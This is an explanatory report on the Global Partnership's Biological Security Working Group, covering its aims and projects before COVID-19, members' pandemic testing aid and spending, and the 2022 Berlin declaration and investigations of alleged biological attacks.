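# The Global Partnership's response to COVID-19 and to deliberate biological events

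## What is the Biological Security Working Group, and what did it do before COVID-19?

The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction is a group of 30 states and the European Union whose members fund projects to stop the spread of nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. Members coordinate the biological projects through its Biological Security Working Group, which first met in 2012. These projects secure stores of dangerous microbes, train laboratory staff, build systems to detect outbreaks early and help governments write laws. By the time COVID-19 appeared, much of the work that members funded resembled public health aid.

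The leaders of the G8, then seven rich democracies and Russia, launched the Partnership at their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, on 27 June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks. The G8 (2002) promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, beginning with projects in Russia. It listed four priority concerns: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling old nuclear submarines, disposing of fissile material and finding work for former weapons scientists. None was specifically biological. The G8 mentioned pathogens most plainly in the last of six accompanying principles, where it called on states to minimize their holdings because smaller stocks give terrorists less to acquire.

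The Global Partnership spent most of its first decade dealing with the legacy of Soviet weapons programs. Russia's declared chemical stockpile alone was 40,000 tonnes, and members helped destroy it until 2017, according to the Partnership's *Chemical Weapons* page. The Partnership's mandate became worldwide in 2008, according to its *Why We Work* page. In 2011, the G8 extended the Partnership past its ten-year term and made biological security one of its priorities. The Arms Control Association's *Global Partnership Revamped in 2012* reports that the Biological Security Working Group began work the next year under an American chair.

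The Global Partnership grew from its original eight members to 25 in 2012 and 31 by 2017. Russia, the first recipient of its assistance, was still a member in 2013 but was no longer one by 2017; the other seven original members had excluded it from the G8 in 2014 over its annexation of Crimea. Most members are European or North American, but Japan, Jordan, Chile and the Philippines also belong. No African state is a member, although many of the biological projects are in Africa and members later set up a joint programme with African partners, the Africa Signature Initiative (SIMBA).

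The country that chairs the G7 each year also holds the Global Partnership's presidency. *U.S. Sets Global Partnership Priorities* (Davenport and Masterson, 2020) describes four working groups: nuclear and radiological security, biological security, chemical security, and a fourth that covers all these materials. The fourth group deals with export controls and with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The groups' scope stays the same from year to year, but the presidency can set priorities for each.

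### How a project comes about

Membership is voluntary, and members pay for and run their own projects. A typical project starts when a country needs help with a problem, such as a collection of dangerous samples that it has no safe place to keep. The country, or an international body such as the World Health Organization (WHO), asks the members for help. If a member with money or expertise is interested, the two sides agree on terms, and the donor's own agency or a contractor does the work. Under the G8's founding guidelines, the terms should, where necessary, let the donor audit the spending, visit the site and suspend the project if it misses its milestones.

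Members call the middle step matchmaking. Britain, which held the presidency in 2013, tried it in the nuclear group that June and described the lessons in the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Materials and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013). The lessons were that governments should send people who run programmes and can discuss funding, and that they should circulate ideas beforehand but treat them discreetly, because the country that would benefit may not have agreed yet. Since the Partnership has no secretariat, whoever submits a proposal also has to make sure it fits the group's priorities. Members and international organisations put forward more than 100 nuclear proposals, but by October members were actively discussing only around 15% of them, and five were close to starting. For biology, the Foreign Office reported funding rather than proposals,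 with well over $40 million in new money during 2013.

The working group can steer members' spending but cannot order it. Members decide by consensus, and a country need not promise any money to join. The chair controls the agenda. When Britain held the presidency in 2013, it took the biological group through its aims in turn over three meetings. It invited the WHO and the world bodies for animal health and for food and agriculture to describe the worst gaps, hoping that members would fill them. Finland, Germany and Sweden came forward with new projects and funding ideas. The group has also run "flagship" projects that several members back together. One dealt with the virus stocks left over from rinderpest, a cattle disease eradicated in 2011. The group still relied on persuasion seven years after the British presidency. An American official told Davenport and Masterson that the United States,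 as chair for 2020, wanted to challenge every partner to contribute substantially.

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, members carried out 182 projects worth close to $534 million, according to the Global Partnership's *GP Annex*. These projects covered every type of weapon, not only biological ones. The dollar total was about half that of 2018, when there were 295 projects worth nearly $1.1 billion, but this doesn't necessarily mean that members halved their effort. The totals depend on which members report (18 did for 2018), and the Global Partnership's *GPWG Annual Project Report (2018)* mixes the full cost of multi-year projects with single-year sums. The same report puts Africa's share of the 2018 money at $116 million, or about 11%. A further $439 million went to projects spanning several regions or the whole world, some of which included African countries.

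### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

Outbreaks can be natural, accidental or deliberate. Most are natural, as when a disease jumps from animals to people or spreads as people travel. An accidental outbreak happens when a pathogen escapes, for instance when a laboratory worker is infected at work and carries the disease home. A deliberate biological event is one that a state, a terrorist group or a lone criminal causes on purpose.

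Biosafety aims to prevent accidents with biological materials. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons and security research centre, defines the goal of biosecurity as preventing unauthorised access to these materials, and their loss, theft, misuse or intentional release. A laboratory that stores Ebola samples needs both. Gloves, training and proper ventilation protect the staff, while locks and an exact inventory guard against loss and theft.

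The Foreign Office argued in 2013, though, that detecting and containing an outbreak takes essentially the same capabilities whatever its origin, and that a system built only for rare attacks will deteriorate from lack of use. If the system also handles ordinary outbreaks every month, the people running it will already know how to use its tools when an attack comes. Bonnie Jenkins, who chaired the Partnership for the United States in 2012, added in her interview with the Arms Control Association that it is not always clear at first whether an outbreak is natural or intentional, so health and security officials need to be working together already.

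The argument applies to surveillance, diagnosis and emergency response, but much less to criminal law, the vetting of staff or the investigation of an attack, which need their own funding.

### The five Deliverables

Members group this work under five shared aims, which they call Deliverables. The Global Partnership's *Biological Security* page dates them to 2010, but the Foreign Office, writing much closer to the event, and a later Global Partnership paper both give 2012. Members updated them in 2018 and 2025.

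The fullest pre-pandemic record of the group's aims and projects is in papers that members submitted to meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. Article X of the treaty commits states to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology as fully as possible, and to avoid hampering one another's development. Donors therefore have a diplomatic reason to publish what they give. The Global Partnership (2018) paper gives the aims as they stood when COVID-19 arrived. It does not sort projects by Deliverable, so projects are matched to Deliverables here based on how members described them.

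1. Secure and account for materials that represent biological proliferation risks. In Sierra Leone, Canada put C$4.3 million into finding every Ebola sample left from the 2014–15 outbreak, then destroying it or moving it to secure storage.
2. Develop and maintain measures to "prevent, prepare for, detect and disrupt" the deliberate misuse of biological agents. Germany handed Tunisia a mobile laboratory in November 2017, trained a rapid response team to use it, and helped to set up a task force for extraordinary biological threats that spans several branches of government.
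3. Strengthen national and international capabilities to identify, confirm or assess, and respond to biological attacks quickly. Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory was installing a simple early-warning system in six African countries to pick out people infected with Ebola.
4. Reinforce the BWC and the other obligations, principles and practices of biological disarmament and non-proliferation. With US$275,000 from Canada, the Verification, Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a non-governmental organisation, helped Latin American and Caribbean states to bring their laws into line with Resolution 1540.
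5. Reduce proliferation risks by promoting safe and responsible conduct. Denmark's US$2.3 million programme in Kenya included eight university workshops on responsible science, which reached about 500 students and staff.

The Global Partnership (2017) still used the 2013 wording, so comparing it with the 2018 paper shows what the 2018 update changed. The update left the first aim as it was. In the second, it replaced "respond to" with "detect and disrupt", which is closer to police and intelligence work than to medicine. In the third, it replaced "networks" with "capabilities". It added an explicit mention of the BWC to the fourth, and of disarmament alongside non-proliferation. It removed "in the biological sciences" from the fifth, which widened that aim, at least on paper, beyond scientists.

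These edits are small, and were made in a year when Canada chaired both the Partnership and, as Parliamentarians for Global Action (2018) noted, the biological group. If anything, they shift the aims towards stopping attackers. Neither version of the five aims mentions natural disease.

The projects themselves hardly changed. Germany's programme in North Africa, the Sierra Leone samples and a Canadian store for dangerous samples in Lagos appear in both papers with much the same descriptions. Most projects ran for two years or more, so the new wording in the 2018 update would have taken time to affect them, and COVID-19 arrived before it could. It is therefore hard to separate the update's effects from the pandemic's in anything members did after 2020.

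### Working with health laboratories

The aims concern attacks, but much of the money went to places that treat and study ordinary disease. Between 2016 and 2018, Germany spent €3.79 million on a network for responding to biological threats in five countries of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara: Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Mauritania and Niger. The network received a mobile laboratory in March 2018, and its response team trained to take the laboratory across borders. The project had both security and development motives, and a German military institute of microbiology ran it with GIZ, the government's development agency.

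Japan's project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was larger and had no apparent security purpose; its description does not mention theft, misuse or attack. From 2017 to 2019, Japan committed ¥2.325 billion (roughly $20 million) to buildings and equipment for the country's national institute for biomedical research, the INRB. The stated aims were to improve the diagnosis of tropical infections and parasites, strengthen basic research and train medical staff.

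Other members explicitly linked health work to security. Britain's Ministry of Defence planned to spend £230,000 on Lassa fever, a haemorrhagic disease, in Nigeria. Bedside tests would speed up treatment and reduce the number of samples that had to be transported or cultured, and so could be stolen. Germany had worked with the health ministries of Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia since 2013. Canada's Global Partnership Program (2018) dated its work with the WHO and the animal health and food organisations at the "health/security interface" to 2009, and had given the WHO about $20 million since 2010. According to its slides, a weapons programme would do this work because, in Canada's reading of the second Deliverable, helping a country fully meet international health regulations makes it better able to prevent, detect and respond to an attack.

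Dated projects with named partners and sums are good evidence that the link between health and security predates the pandemic by a decade. It is much less certain how far the working group was responsible for these projects. Article X is broad enough for members to report almost any peaceful biological aid, and the 2017 paper includes an Italian project on HIV treatment for mothers and children in Mozambique. Japan might well have paid for the Congolese institute even if the working group had never existed.

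The papers also do not establish that partner countries became safer. In 2018, members assessed that their cooperation had contributed "significantly" to reducing biological threats, but they mostly reported outputs, such as laboratories handed over, workshops held, and 86 Kenyan laboratories surveyed for gaps in security. When the G8 debated whether to extend the Partnership in 2011, Germany worried that smaller projects would make it harder to tell whether the money was working, according to the Arms Control Association. A Canadian official said in January 2013 that such concerns had "largely abated" because new projects were producing measurable results. That is easy to believe for submarines and nerve gas, because what is left can be counted, but a laboratory's readiness for an outbreak is much harder to measure before one happens.

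## What did members do when COVID-19 spread, and what did they learn from it?

In 2020, members of the Global Partnership helped partner countries test for COVID-19, mostly through laboratories they had already equipped and staff they had already trained. They also started some new projects, and Canada made one very large grant, probably for vaccines. Travel restrictions delayed projects unrelated to the pandemic.

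The Biological Security Working Group moved its meetings online that year. Members received requests for help with protective equipment, and at a plenary in June they described their COVID-19 projects to one another. Each government decided what to send and to whom.

### Laboratories that already existed

Ghana is the best-documented case. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *How Canada paved the road for COVID-19 testing in Ghana* traces the testing effort back to 2012, when Ghana asked Canada for help with safety and security problems at its veterinary laboratories. They were poorly equipped, and there were worries about unsecured samples of deadly pathogens in the region. Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program, which pays for the country's Global Partnership projects, built three containment laboratories in Accra, Pong-Tamale and Takoradi and handed them over in 2014.

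The laboratories had buildings, but by 2018 they still lacked written procedures, testing supplies and trained staff, so the Canadian agency paired its own laboratories with Ghana's veterinary service. In 2019, Ghanaian staff went to Canada to learn how to detect anthrax, avian influenza and African swine fever, and that November four Canadians travelled to Ghana to practise high-containment work with them. Canada also paid for real-time PCR machines. PCR copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, so a machine bought for bird flu can also detect a human coronavirus if it has the right reagents.

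One of the agency's scientists organised another training session in February 2020, the month Africa recorded its first case. All three laboratories tested samples for Ghana's health authorities, starting with the one in Accra. Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025) adds that the only laboratory then testing for COVID-19 in Ghana could not keep up. Neither account gives the number of samples that the veterinary laboratories tested, so neither shows how much they helped.

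The timing was also lucky. The training that made the laboratories useful in the pandemic came seven years after Ghana's request. If the virus had arrived in early 2018, Ghana would have had the three buildings but not the new machines or the people trained to run them.

Germany also worked through existing partners. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Biosecurity* (2020), the German army's microbiology institute had been sending diagnostic materials to Georgia's disease control centre since January 2020. In February and April, the institute sent two teams to Tunisia and Mali to train local staff in COVID-19 testing. Both countries already had access to mobile laboratories from Germany, and by May Tunisia's diagnostics team was using a mobile laboratory to support the health ministry around the country. The Global Partnership later reported that the Sahel network, to which Mali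 belonged, had supported the regional response to COVID-19 in 2021.

In Sudan, Germany supplied test kits to people who already knew how to use them. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, had taught PCR at two laboratories in Khartoum for several years, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Assistance with COVID‑19 diagnostics* (2020). In early May 2020, it provided kits for up to 2,500 samples, enough to help two laboratories through a shortage but far too few for a national testing programme. The Foreign Office published the article that same month, too soon to report how many of the tests Sudan had used or what the results were.

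Germany provided some of its help remotely. The development agency GIZ supported the Sudanese authorities with an online workshop on checking the quality of locally made masks. The Bernhard Nocht Institute, which specialises in tropical medicine, was preparing COVID-19 lessons for an online platform.

In Southeast Asia, Canada had funded information sharing rather than laboratories. It supported a network of emergency operations centres in the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The network's members already knew one another and met over Zoom before the pandemic began, which Global Affairs Canada says made it much easier to share information. In 2018, Canada also began funding a C$4.5 million project with BlueDot, a Canadian company that looks for signs of outbreaks in large datasets. The project produced regular risk analyses, which ASEAN posted on its health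 emergencies portal. The Global Partnership called the project "highly impactful" during the pandemic, but did not identify any decision that a government made differently because of it.

### New projects

Members also started projects because of COVID-19. The smallest was in Laos, where Canada spent C$168,079 in 2020 on protective equipment, reagents and other testing supplies for the Institut Pasteur du Laos. Canada then committed C$5.52 million to a 2021–2025 project with the institute. This project is meant to help Laos investigate new viruses that spread from animals to people, and to reduce the threat of such viruses being used deliberately.

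Canada paid for the components of 20 mobile laboratories in South Africa, including their installation and certification. Global Affairs Canada's *Mobile COVID diagnostic laboratories for South Africa* puts the cost at C$1,396,768, or about C$70,000 per laboratory. Canada classified half of the money as COVID-19 control and half as reducing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which fits the project's stated aim of helping South Africa respond both to COVID-19 and to other outbreaks "of security concern". The project began in June 2020, and all the components were in place by February 2022. Global Affairs Canada reports this delivery as the project's result, but does not report how many tests the laboratories carried out.

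The European Union's LABPLUS Africa was much larger, at €10 million over three years. The EU planned to strengthen the Institut Pasteur in Dakar, Senegal, as a regional training centre and to use mobile laboratories to bring testing to places that lacked it. The project covered 22 other African countries. The Global Partnership's 2022 list of members' projects gives neither a start date nor any results for it, so the entry is evidence of little beyond what the EU intended.

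The United States funded emergency operations centres in Ghana through the Noguchi Memorial Institute for Medical Research. Three regional centres were already working when a fourth opened in October 2022. Staff used the centres to track COVID-19 cases, vaccinations and rumours, and to watch for meningitis and mpox.

As part of Mexico's contribution, its security agencies guarded road shipments of biological material in March and June 2021 from the national diagnostic institute to a high-security laboratory in Mexico City, where scientists were to isolate the COVID-19 virus and work on an antibody test. Most pandemic projects on the list dealt with detecting or controlling the disease, but this one also addressed the risk that someone might steal the samples.

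Not all of the testing aid that members gave was Global Partnership work. Canada spent C$2.5 million on a project with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, which bought 229,900 COVID-19 tests. Global Affairs Canada's *Support for Africa Centres for Disease Control to Accelerate COVID-19 Testing* lists the project under the ministry's Africa branch and classifies all of the money as COVID-19 control. This report therefore does not count it as threat reduction work, although Canada's threat reduction programme separately funded biosafety and biosecurity at Africa CDC.

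### Projects that the pandemic held up

The pandemic also disrupted the group's ordinary work. To help Sierra Leone respond to future outbreaks, Canada had paid for a secure laboratory and sample store there for Ebola and other especially dangerous pathogens. Builders finished it in February 2020, but the pandemic delayed the final checks and the handover, and Canada had to pay for two more years of maintenance and servicing.

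Other projects shrank, moved online or were delayed. The Netherlands and an American non-profit organisation had planned to help five countries in North Africa and the Middle East keep inventories of their dangerous pathogens. They cut the project back to Jordan alone, where the work included a one-day virtual meeting. Britain postponed seminars for African animal health laboratories until 2023. Canada began a project in 2019 that included consulting Caribbean governments about their laboratories, but the consultations did not take place until 2022.

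An American project in Tanzania could move only part of its training online. It was setting up a school for technicians who check biosafety cabinets, the ventilated enclosures that protect laboratory staff from the microbes they handle. Ten future instructors took an introductory course online in August 2021, which kept the project going, but the practical training had to wait until February 2022 because they needed cabinets to work on. Technicians from five African countries attended the first full course that year.

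Canada had the same problem. Its Weapons Threat Reduction Program sets aside about C$3 million a year for other government departments, whose experts help carry out projects. These departments spent C$2.7 million in 2019–20 but only C$1.7 million in each of the next two years, largely because the experts could not travel, according to Global Affairs Canada. Spending recovered to C$3 million by 2023–24.

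### How much money went to the pandemic?

The Global Partnership's 2022 list is the broadest record of what members did in these years. Canada submitted it to the BWC's review conference that December as a compendium of work relevant to Article X. It covers 311 projects that 20 members funded or carried out between 2017 and 2022, with a stated value of more than US$1.6 billion.

That total does not measure spending on COVID-19. Some of the largest projects ended before the pandemic, including five entries for US Defense Department work in 2017 and 2018 that total $159 million. Others have no obvious link to foreign aid, such as the $18.6 million that the United States reported for regulating dangerous pathogens in its own laboratories. Even when an entry mentions COVID-19, its value usually covers the whole project. Germany's programme in Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia received €28.4 million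 from 2013 to 2019 and €5 million from 2020 to 2022, but only an unstated part of the second sum went to the pandemic response.

The total is also unreliable. Several projects appear twice, including Germany's Sahel network and Denmark's programme in Kenya. The United States withheld the value of its Defense Department projects for 2021 and 2022. One American project in Bangladesh is listed at $177,465,000, more than a tenth of the total, for work such as certifying biosafety cabinets, training staff and improving ten veterinary laboratories. A similar American project in India cost $180,000, so the Bangladesh figure may well be a misprint for $177,465.

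Canada's accounts give a much clearer picture, but of only one member. Global Affairs Canada reports that its Weapons Threat Reduction Program, which covers every type of weapon, spent C$66 million in 2019–20, C$167 million in 2020–21 and C$84 million in 2021–22. Biological projects account for all of the increase in 2020–21. Spending on them rose from C$19 million to C$122 million that year, then fell to C$25 million the next. The programme's total spending in 2021–22 was still higher than in 2019–20, mainly because Canada spent more on chemical security in response to the war in Ukraine.

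One COVID-19 project worth C$90 million accounts for most of the surge. The recipient was almost certainly the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development. CEPI received C$110 million from the biological programme over six years, while the next largest recipient, the WHO, received C$25 million. No other biological project in those six years cost more than C$10.5 million.

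The money came from a special allocation rather than the programme's regular budget, so Canada did not have to cancel C$90 million of other threat reduction work, but the increase was also temporary. Biological spending was C$22 million in 2022–23 and about C$20 million in 2023–24, close to its level in the year before the pandemic.

### What the Canadian evaluation found

The same evaluation is the most thorough outside assessment of any member's pandemic work. Goss Gilroy, a private consulting firm, carried it out for the ministry. The firm reviewed documents, spending records, 12 international datasets and more than 70 publications. It held 19 general interviews with officials and outside experts, and another 84 for case studies of the nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons projects. For each case study, it also reviewed the files of up to ten projects. Its evaluators visited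 partners in Europe, Laos and Thailand, but not in Ghana.

The evaluators concluded from the pandemic that earlier spending on biosafety and biosecurity had increased countries' ability to respond. Their evidence was the testing in Ghana and the ASEAN network of emergency centres. Both are good examples of existing capacity that proved useful in the crisis. But the programme had 114 biological projects over six years, and the evaluators did not report how many of the others had been useful.

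Their finding on COVID-19 also leaves out most of the spending, because it does not cover what the C$90 million project achieved. They had included the pandemic in their review partly because it brought the programme so much extra funding. The laboratories in Ghana and the network in Southeast Asia, which the finding does cover, cost far less. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that modest, long-running projects can be useful in a pandemic, but it does not support any claim about the emergency spending.

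More broadly, the evaluators acknowledged that they had found "limited documented evidence of outcome achievement". Older projects did not have to report on outcomes, and most of the newer ones had not run long enough to show any. Where documents were lacking, the evaluators relied on interviews. They spoke to the intended beneficiaries of only a few projects, so much of the evidence came from people who ran the programme or received its money. Those people know the work best, but they have reasons to speak well of it.

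### The lessons that members drew

In 2021, the United States and Germany each presented lessons from the pandemic to a meeting of BWC experts. The United States said that redirecting existing programmes had been faster than starting new ones. Germany said that countries could not build capacity from scratch during a crisis.

The American lesson fits most of the cases. Germany was sending materials to Georgia in January 2020 and training people in Tunisia and Mali by April, before Canada's project in South Africa had begun. But some new projects were fast too. Canada supplied Laos within the year and sharply increased its biological spending in the first financial year of the pandemic. In both cases, the recipient already had expert staff and needed only supplies or money. Having a capable organisation to receive the help may have mattered most, and existing programmes were an easy way to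 find one.

Redirecting a programme also takes resources away from its original work, and none of these accounts measures how much. Canada equipped Ghana's veterinary laboratories to find anthrax and bird flu. If staff spent months testing human samples, they may have had less time for animal diseases, including those a terrorist might use.

Germany's lesson is harder to check, because none of these projects tried to build a testing system from nothing. South Africa already had a national laboratory service, and LABPLUS Africa started from an established institute in Dakar. The closest case is the Sierra Leone laboratory, whose opening was delayed by the pandemic even though it had a finished building and a committed donor. Ghana's experience also supports Germany's view, since its laboratories needed years of further work after the handover before they were ready.

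Both lessons also serve the interests of the countries that offered them. The United States and Germany had run biological programmes abroad for years, and both lessons support continuing to fund such programmes between crises. The lessons may still be right, but the evidence comes mainly from donors describing projects that worked. A fairer assessment would compare countries that had received this help with similar countries that had not, looking at how soon each could test for COVID-19 and how many people it tested.

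## How did the pandemic change what members said and planned about deliberate attacks?

Within months of the first COVID-19 outbreaks, senior officials cited the pandemic as a warning of what a biological attack could do. Global Partnership members repeated the warning in a 2022 joint declaration, but mostly promised to continue existing work. They did not rewrite their shared aims until 2025, when they added investigating attacks and working out who was responsible.

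### The warnings of 2020

In April 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed for the Security Council eight risks that the pandemic posed to peace and security (*The UNSG's Remarks to the Security Council on the COVID-19 Pandemic*). The sixth was that the lack of preparedness it had exposed gave "a window onto how a bioterrorist attack might unfold" and might also make an attack more likely, since non-state groups could get hold of virulent strains.

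Guterres was more specific in July. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020) reproduces his warning that preparations might fall short if someone made a disease more virulent or released it in several places at once. A simultaneous release would not give governments the notice, at least a few weeks, that many had as COVID-19 spread from country to country. His main remedy was still ordinary health work. He called effective action against natural disease the "best counter to biological weapons" and said strong public and veterinary health systems were a deterrent to developing them.

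The United States, which held the presidency that year, also worried that the pandemic might inspire attacks. An American official told Davenport and Masterson in June that hostile actors were "paying attention to the consequences of the current pandemic" and might become interested in biological weapons. Neither the official nor Guterres named a group that was trying to acquire them. It is hard to tell whether the pandemic made attacks more likely, or whether good health systems deter them, because specialists don't know why attacks are so rare. At a 2026 workshop summarised by CGSR (2026), the global security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, specialists found "no good explanation" for the near absence of biological attacks. The technical barriers seem low, but attackers may prefer other weapons, or the taboo may be stronger than people assume.

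Christopher Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, opened the Partnership's online plenary on 30 June. He told members that preventing bioterrorism and preparing for biological incidents should be a major focus of their work (Ford 2020, *The Global Partnership*). He also said that an outbreak could interrupt nuclear and chemical security projects, so members had to find ways to keep these going.

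Ford also reminded members that Syria, Russia, North Korea and the Islamic State group had used chemical weapons in recent years. The American official told Davenport and Masterson that restoring the norm against such weapons was still to be the "centerpiece" of the Partnership's work in 2020. This was reasonable, because the chemical attacks had already happened and the biological ones were hypothetical. Biological security gained attention that year, but restoring the norm against chemical weapons remained the presidency's first priority.

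Trevor Smith, of Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program, argued in *A global partnership to mitigate biological threats* (2021) that cooperation between animal health and security bodies could reduce threats "whether natural, accidental or deliberate in origin". His main example was the COVID-19 testing in Ghana. This is good evidence that a veterinary laboratory can help in a natural human outbreak, but it does not show whether such cooperation would reduce the threat of deliberate attacks.

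By April 2022, this was the members' common position. In the Global Partnership's *GP Statement to the Preparatory Committee* (2022), they told the other parties to the BWC that their cooperation significantly reduced threats of all three kinds. They had funded or carried out 55 relevant projects in 2021, worth more than €237 million. The Deliverables quoted in the statement still had their 2018 wording.

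### The Berlin declaration

Germany made biological threats a priority of its 2022 presidency. Members met in Berlin that October and issued the Global Partnership's *Declaration on Biological Security* (2022), also called the Berlin Lines of Action. They wrote that COVID-19 had shown the harm new pathogens could cause, whatever their origin, and that both states and non-state groups posed biological threats. The declaration lists 29 of the 31 members as signatories, all except Jordan and Kazakhstan, and gives no reason for their absence.

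The eight lines mix commitments with requests and expressions of support:

| Line of action | What members commit to | What they only support, request or offer to explore |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Projects | Continue biological projects, guided by the Deliverables | |
| 2. The BWC | | Call for constructive talks and for decisions on compliance and transparency; support an expert group |
| 3. New science | Raise awareness of the risks; work more with scientists, business and civil society | Support regular scientific reviews under the BWC; explore ways to reduce the risks |
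| 4. Disinformation | Denounce Russian disinformation; be as open as possible about projects; keep working with Ukraine | |
| 5. Investigations | Help to keep the UN's investigation mechanism equipped and independent | Explore cooperation with health emergency bodies |
| 6. Africa | Intensify the Africa Signature Initiative | Support efforts to bring more countries into the BWC |
| 7. Gender | Raise awareness of the gender-related effects of biological threats and take account of them in projects | |
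| 8. Health and security | Continue to champion cooperation between the two fields | |

None of the lines includes a sum of money or a deadline for members' own work, and in several, members only promise to continue what they were already doing. The clearest additions concern risks from new science: research with peaceful aims that others could misuse, DNA synthesis (making genetic material to order) and cyberattacks on biological facilities. Members committed only to raising awareness of these risks and looking for suitable measures.

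The declaration's first line also summarises the Deliverables loosely. It shortens the third, which was about identifying and responding to biological attacks, to "enhance regional surveillance networks", a goal any health ministry might have. This may only be for brevity, but it suggests that the drafters saw little difference between watching for disease and preparing for an attack.

Susanne Baumann, a state secretary at the German foreign ministry, put more emphasis on deliberate attacks in her speech at the conference. *Global Partnership States Commit to Biosecurity Actions* (Davenport, 2022) reports that she described the pandemic as a reminder of the damage a new pathogen can do and called for a reassessment of defences against anyone who might use disease as a weapon.

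### Investigating an alleged attack

The UN mechanism in the fifth line is the Secretary-General's Mechanism, through which the Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The UN General Assembly established it, and the Security Council endorsed it. It is the only international instrument for investigating alleged biological weapons use. The BWC has no inspectors. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025) explains that a country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, but the Council has no set procedure for acting on the complaint.

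The mechanism relies on laboratories that countries make available. Spiez Laboratory (2025), a Swiss government institute, warns that this network depends on sustained government support. The pledge in Berlin to keep the mechanism properly resourced addressed this weakness, although members did not say how much they would pay. Britain has since funded training for the mechanism, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025).

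From 19 to 28 September 2022, the Robert Koch Institute hosted a field exercise in Berlin with the UN's disarmament office. The exercise simulated an investigation into the alleged use of a biological weapon, according to *Practicing Investigations of Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, which sent an observer. In an article published by the Global Partnership (2023), the Robert Koch Institute says experts collected samples as they would on a real mission.

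Nine days after the exercise ended, members declared that it had "demonstrated the operational readiness of the mechanism". The institute had not yet published its evaluation. An exercise can test whether a team can deploy and take usable samples, but not whether a hostile government would let the team in. In a later report, PRIF also judged the mechanism operational, but noted that attackers might exploit the difficulty of tracing a biological attack to its source.

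Members wanted to preserve the mechanism's independence while exploring links with health emergency bodies, two goals that could conflict. When the cause of an outbreak is unclear, health workers usually arrive first and take the earliest samples, which investigators would later need. But health workers depend on the local government's cooperation, and a government that thinks they are gathering evidence against it may hide an outbreak. In the declaration, members promised only to explore cooperation and did not explain how they would handle this conflict.

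### How far do shared capacities go?

The British Foreign Office's 2013 argument for shared capacities is strongest for diagnosis and surveillance. A PCR test detects anthrax however it reached the patient, and a surveillance system can detect an unusual cluster of sick cattle before anyone knows the cause. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) goes further in the Global Partnership's *Bringing the animal health and security sectors closer together*, saying that countries can tackle deliberate and accidental releases by strengthening their existing systems for laboratory safety, surveillance and rapid response.

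The argument is weaker once someone suspects an attack. A doctor needs to know what is making a patient ill, but an investigator also has to establish where a sample came from, who has handled it since, and whether the strain matches one that a suspect could have obtained. In *Challenges and Gaps in Bioterrorism's Detection and Investigation*, Kim and Ewann (2025) draw on the experience of INTERPOL, the international police organisation where they both work. They found that bioterrorism is very difficult to detect and that many countries still want guidance on examining contaminated evidence. Britain's strategy treats this investigative work as a separate capability, making the health security agency responsible for disease surveillance and the Ministry of Defence responsible for microbial forensics, which traces a pathogen to its source.

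Exercise Phoenix, in February 2023, gives more direct evidence. WOAH, INTERPOL and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ran it with money from Canada's threat reduction programme. Veterinary and law enforcement officials from 12 countries in North Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia met for four days in Jordan, Thailand and Tunisia to discuss a fictional terrorist attack with an animal disease. The organisers gave the vets and the police different information, so neither group could understand the situation without the other.

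*Exercise Phoenix* (Gibson, Donachie and colleagues, 2023) reported that countries could use their existing emergency structures in such an attack, which supports the shared-capacity argument. But it also described problems that better laboratories would not solve. The countries needed plans specific to biological threats, some did not routinely include their veterinary services in emergency management, and they had no agreed definition of agro-terrorism, which the organisers summed up as "no law, no crime". In a later presentation, also titled *Exercise Phoenix*, Donachie (2026) added another such problem, which is that exchanging information involves risks for individuals, agencies and countries, and so requires trust and sometimes formal agreements.

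Phoenix was a discussion exercise, so it could not test whether anyone would actually find the pathogen or preserve the evidence. Independent evaluators led the assessment, but the organisers' public slides do not include results for each country. The pandemic did not prompt the exercise, as WOAH's *Animal health emergencies* dates the project behind it to October 2018. COVID-19 did disrupt the preparations, so only two of the three regions held training workshops beforehand.

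WOAH says there is "little doubt" that a decade of support from the Partnership has reduced the risk of accidents and deliberate releases, but offers no measurement. It also says Phoenix exposed shortcomings that seriously hamper countries' ability to respond to bioterrorism. WOAH has since used Canadian money to build a system for managing such incidents. In April 2026, WOAH and INTERPOL taught officials from nine countries how to manage a biological crime scene and keep a record of who handles the evidence.

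Shared capacity can also create new risks. *Global Biosecurity*, by the consultancy Grey Dynamics, argues that the number of laboratories at the highest containment level has grown to 60 worldwide without matching improvements in safety, which makes both accidents and misuse more likely. That figure is of little use for judging the diagnostic and mobile laboratories that members often fund. But WOAH says that handling dangerous pathogens for diagnosis in those laboratories is risky without proper safeguards, and that laboratories in poorer countries struggle to keep operating. More testing sites speed up diagnosis, but they also create more opportunities to steal samples unless donors or governments keep paying for security after the sites open.

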